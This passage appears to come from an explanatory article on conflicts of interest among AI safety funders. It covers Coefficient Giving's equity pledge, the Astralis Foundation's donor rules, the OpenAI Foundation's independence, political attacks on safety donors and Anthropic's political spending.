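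Coefficient has a rule that addresses part of that second worry. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and in October 2026 it announced that by default it would give any resulting shares directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the shares will produce no cash for some time.

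The choice of recipient is clever, because a malaria charity has no reason to take sides on AI regulation. But the separation is incomplete, because Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If the charity sells its shares for $100 million, Good Ventures could give it $100 million less and spend the difference elsewhere, and Coefficient would then have benefited indirectly from the shares. The rule also covers only future investments by Coefficient itself, so it does not apply to the stake in Anthropic that Moskovitz already had.

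The Astralis Foundation has the strictest policy of the three. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and it avoids relying on any one donor. Astralis has therefore ruled out what may soon be the largest source of money in its field, though a small fund can manage without that money more easily than the whole field could. At least some organisations that investigate AI companies would benefit from a funder like this, whatever the others do.

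The OpenAI Foundation has no comparable separation from OpenAI. Its wealth is a stake in the company, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its AI resilience team. The foundation says Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined its board in September 2026. He brings expertise and some record of independence. A better test of the foundation's independence will be whether it funds research that embarrasses OpenAI, but outsiders cannot check that until it publishes its safety grants.

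### Attacks from the political right

In 2023 most critics of the safety donors were researchers who worked on present-day harms, but by 2025 some of the loudest were allies of President Trump. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would favour it over start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers, and that the California safety law it had backed spared smaller companies. His second point is stronger because anyone can check it against the text of the law.

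Other attacks focused on the size of the donors' network. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, published a map of $2.879 billion in funding for work on existential risk. The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, has attacked the same donors.

Weiss-Blatt's total combines money that donors have already given with money they are only projected to give. Adding Manifund's figures in the same way gives $2.4 billion, but more than three quarters of that is the $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026, and only $566 million is money they gave in 2025. Such a total is a fair guide to the donors' ambitions, but it is far higher than what they have spent on influencing anyone, particularly since much of the money pays for laboratory research.

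Weiss-Blatt's claim that funding is concentrated is better supported, because a few donors supply most of the money. But this concentration doesn't show why they gave it or whether they are wrong about the risks.

Some of the criticism has little to do with AI. Olson reports that the Trump White House has dwelt on effective altruists' concern for animals and their comparisons of the value of different lives. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Amodei called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's. Amodei wrote the post more than a decade before Anthropic existed, to explain how he had chosen a charity. Health economists make similar comparisons whenever a budget cannot cover every treatment. The ratio does not help determine whether Anthropic's donors have a conflict of interest, though people may well find it repellent.

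### Political spending is separate

Anthropic also gives money to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates and campaigns on AI policy. According to Anthropic, the group wants AI companies to disclose more about how they manage risks, and opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. It also favours export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. These aims are much closer to advanced AI safety than to work on discrimination or surveillance.

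This money pays for political persuasion rather than research or services, so it should not appear in any total of grants to either agenda. Anthropic has promised that nobody will use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. The promise does not cover the company's revenue, which Anthropic can still spend on politics.
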